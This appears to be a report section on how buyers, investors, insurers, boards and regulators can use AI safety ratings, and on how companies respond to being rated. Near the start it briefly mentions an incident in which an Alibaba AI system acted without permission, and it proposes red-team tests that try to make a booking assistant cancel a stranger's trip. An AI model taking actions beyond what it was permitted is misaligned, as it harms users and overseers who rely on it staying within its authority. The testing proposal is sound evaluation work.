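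The laboratory should test the whole assistant, including the buyer's instructions, filters and booking tools. Alibaba's C- is partly based on a different Qwen model from the one the buyer would download. The Future of Life Institute also records an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, although reviewers thought the company handled it properly. An assistant that can change bookings could also act without permission, so the tests should include attempts to make it cancel a stranger's trip.

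If the laboratory makes 300 varied attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. (With no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) The buyer could then reasonably choose Qwen despite its lower overall grade. If the tests go badly, the buyer should reject the model rather than lower the minimum. It must also check matters that no safety grade settles, such as American allegations, which Alibaba denies, that Alibaba has ties to the Chinese military. The allegations could matter if the buyer has government clients.

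### Investors

The current harms and governance domains are the most relevant to investors, because lawsuits and weak oversight can cost shareholders money. But a grade doesn't show how large the losses might be, and it may cover only part of the company they invest in. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so someone who buys SpaceX shares for its rocket business also becomes a part owner of xAI, which received a failing grade.

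Investors already use a rating to press technology companies, though it measures published ethics policies and not frontier safety. *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores large companies, describes a coalition of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management. The investors use the alliance's scores of 200 technology companies to decide what to ask for. PRI (2025), a network for responsible investors, gave the coalition an award.

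By November 2025, the investors had approached 76 companies, of which 52 had responded and 31 had agreed to meet. In the first phase, 19 of 44 targeted companies published their first AI principles. Some told the coalition privately that the pressure had led them to publish, or to publish sooner. However, the alliance claims only a correlation, and companies also face pressure from regulators and customers.

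The investors had much less success with the largest developers. Microsoft engaged with them, but Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta mostly did not.

Requiring companies to have published AI principles as a minimum would also work badly across countries. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 33 Chinese companies in the benchmark (18%) had published any by 2025, compared with 64% of the Japanese ones. The alliance suggests that clearer government guidance explains much of Japan's lead. An investor who excluded companies without principles would drop the other 27 Chinese companies, partly because of where they are based.

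Shareholders can also vote on AI-related proposals. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) counts 18 that went to a vote in 2025. Eight won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five of them more than 30%. But Majority Action, which campaigns for investors to use their votes, found the largest American asset managers "noticeably silent" on the subject.

### Insurers

An insurer usually covers a business that uses AI, so the developer's grade describes only part of the risk. Two companies could build on the same model, one to summarise meetings and the other to approve loans, and would have very different claims. The current harms domain gives some idea of how the model might fail, but the insurer has to examine the customer's system and estimate the size of a likely claim.

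The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) rates the AI system itself. It tests an AI product with thousands of simulated attacks before arranging insurance, which the insurer Beazley issues, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that products that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less if their cars have airbags.

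Much of the insurance market is less careful. Technology companies can add AI cover to a standard liability policy without any assessment of their AI. Other insurers have begun to exclude AI risks altogether, according to Trout, who works for AIUC.

Insurers would probably rely more on ratings if they could compare them with insurance claims, but they have few claims to use. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warns that unreliable evaluations make AI risk hard to price, and that insurers can't independently examine the most advanced models when developers restrict access to them (reported in Risk & Insurance, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*, 2026).

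Ordinary insurance policies are also poorly suited to catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by GovAI, suggests separate arrangements for these, including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers. Members would help pay for one another's disasters, so they would have a strong reason to demand better evidence of safety than a public grade.

### Boards

A board can do more with individual indicators than with grades, because an indicator points to something managers can change. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic had the highest average of the nine companies, 5.7, but every company got zero for checking, for at least a year after an investigation, that nobody had punished the employee who raised the concern. Any of the boards could order such checks at its next meeting.

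The institute also describes good practice that a board could use as a target. In an anonymous survey, at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and the company should have had no credible case of retaliation in the previous two years. The board would have to hire someone outside management to run the survey, because managers whose bonuses depend on the result might pressure staff to answer favorably.

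No company appears to have tied executives' pay to an outside AI safety grade, and doing so would be a bad idea while replacing one reviewer can change the score. Tying pay to simple counts is risky too. The software company SAP has put about 1,500 AI projects through a mandatory ethics assessment. If SAP paid executives according to that number, they could raise it by approving more projects with less thought. A better target would be the share of releases for which the safety team finished every required test before launch, with internal auditors checking a random sample.

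The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reports that 49% of American investors surveyed wanted board oversight of AI written into a committee charter or similar document. Investors can easily check a charter, but they would need to read the committee's minutes to see whether it ever questioned a launch.

### Regulators

A regulator with few inspectors could use the AI Safety Index's risk assessment and current harms domains to choose which companies to inspect first. It should compare the expected harm from each company rather than simply start with the lowest grade. If one company has a 30% chance of a serious breach that would cause one unit of harm, and another has a 10% chance of a breach that would cause ten, the expected harm is 0.3 for the first and 1.0 for the second. The regulator should therefore inspect the second company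 first, even though it is more careful. The index doesn't estimate the probability of a breach or the harm it would cause, so the regulator would have to judge for itself how capable each company's models are and how many people use them.

The evidence behind the grades can be more useful than the grades. For example, the Future of Life Institute cites a survey answer in which OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body about serious incidents. California requires such reports within 15 days, so an official could ask how OpenAI's staff would meet the deadline, though the survey answer doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken a law.

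No regulator appears to have used an AI safety rating in this way yet. The institute has made it easier by matching its indicators to provisions in the European code of practice and American state laws. Any regulator that tries it should also inspect some companies at random, so that a good grade doesn't rule out an inspection. Inspectors will then spend some time at companies with nothing wrong.

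### How companies respond to being rated

The best evidence that ratings change conduct comes from research on pollution. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies while KLD, an agency that rated firms for socially minded investors, expanded its coverage from about 650 companies in 2000 to about 3,000 in 2003. Companies didn't choose when KLD would start rating them, which made the expansion a kind of natural experiment. The study compared changes in toxic emissions at newly rated companies with changes at companies KLD had not rated.

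Companies with poor ratings later improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those that could make cheap improvements. Some might have improved anyway after a bad year, but the comparison with unrated companies makes this less likely. Ratings may also affect companies indirectly. Sharkey and Bromley's *Can ratings have indirect effects?* (2015) found that companies often cut emissions when more of their peers had ratings, although the effect varied with the company's own rating and with its competitors.

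Chatterji and Toffel measured emissions, which a company can't reduce by publishing a policy. AI has no equivalent measure, so the evidence so far mostly covers whether companies talk to raters and what they publish.

Five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter 2025 index. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called the response "a win for transparency". Five also answered in summer 2026, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Alibaba and DeepSeek declined both times, and Mistral declined the first time it was included. Z.ai answered but skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

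Between the summers of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic joined OpenAI in publishing a whistleblowing policy, and Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report AI risks. The index may have encouraged these changes, but California's whistleblower protections came into force in the same period, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Public ratings and private pressure from investors seem to reach different companies. Of the 76 companies that the investor coalition approached, 19 engaged only with the World Benchmarking Alliance's public benchmark and 17 only with the investors. The first group had about twice the average revenue of the second, mainly because it included a few very large companies. A public score may therefore work better than private pressure for the largest developers.

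### Better documents, same practice

Once a grade affects sales or premiums, a company has a reason to improve it as easily as possible, and writing a document is usually easier than changing how engineers work. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of its suggestions mainly involve publishing something, while others would require real change, such as ending the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the company's safety advisers.

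Z.ai could raise its overall grade from a D- to a D by publishing a safety framework that earned a C, even if it tested its next model no better than the last. Its current grade for safety frameworks is a D-, which means a score below 1.0. A C is 2.0, so the change would raise its overall score by at least 0.17, from 0.88 to 1.05 or more.

Something similar has already happened with AI ethics. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* reports that 77 of the 200 companies in the Alliance's benchmark had published AI principles by 2025, up from 52 in 2023. But only 24 explained how they governed AI internally, and none showed that it had comprehensively assessed the effects of its AI on human rights.

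Meta's whistleblowing policies scored 4.7 out of 10, partly because of its survey answers. At the time, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir and faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

Raters can guard against unkept promises by giving full credit for a document only when somebody has checked a sample of what it promises. For a testing policy, a reviewer could pick three recent releases and ask for the dated results. This costs far more than reading a website. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest audit costs at least $300,000, so checking nine companies would cost at least $2.7 million. A rater might have to cover fewer companies, and those that refused access would need a separate label so that readers didn't mistake refusal for failure.

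### Who pays the rater

The AI Safety Index doesn't depend on fees from the companies it grades, which protects its reviewers from financial pressure from those companies. But the reviewers are volunteers, which limits how much work they can do. A rater that buyers and insurers relied on would need more money, and the companies with the most to gain from a grade would be the most willing to pay.

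A rater may be too lenient when the company it rates is paying for the rating. Bond issuers usually pay the credit-rating agencies that rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. The pollution audits in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, are another example.

AIUC's position is more complicated because it helps set the standard, certifies products against it and arranges the insurance. A certifier that has to pay claims has a good reason to be strict, but one that earns money on each policy while a separate insurer pays the claims has a reason to pass more products. A customer should therefore ask who would lose money if the certificate is wrong.

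One safeguard is a common fund that pays raters, assigns them to companies and has a second team repeat some of the work. If nine companies each had a $1 million audit every year and repeat checks added 20% to the cost, the fund would need $10.8 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.24% of revenue. Developers could afford this, but they would lose the right to choose an auditor they trust with their secrets. There might also be too few qualified auditors with no ties to the industry.

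### The trouble with cut-offs

Suppose an insurer offers 20% off a $2 million premium to any company with at least a C, which requires a score of 2.0. Google DeepMind, with 2.01, would qualify for the $400,000 discount by a hundredth of a point. Anthropic, with 2.66, would get no further discount by improving, and Mistral, with 0.33, would be too far below the cutoff to have much reason to try. Only companies near the cutoff would have much reason to raise their scores, and they would probably work on whichever indicator was easiest to improve.

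The insurer could instead take 10% off the premium for each point, with fractions of a point counted proportionally. Meta would then save money by improving from 1.32 to 1.8, although it would still be below a C. A single reviewer can raise or lower the score by 0.06 points, which would change the premium by only $12,000.

A sliding scale has drawbacks too. It rewards small changes in score that may be noise, and companies will argue over every hundredth of a point. It also lets a strength in one domain offset a dangerous weakness in another. The insurer can prevent that by refusing cover to any company that scores below a minimum in risk assessment, for example, but this brings back a cut-off. It should set that minimum at the level below which it would actually refuse cover, and have someone review the evidence before rejecting a company that narrowly misses it.
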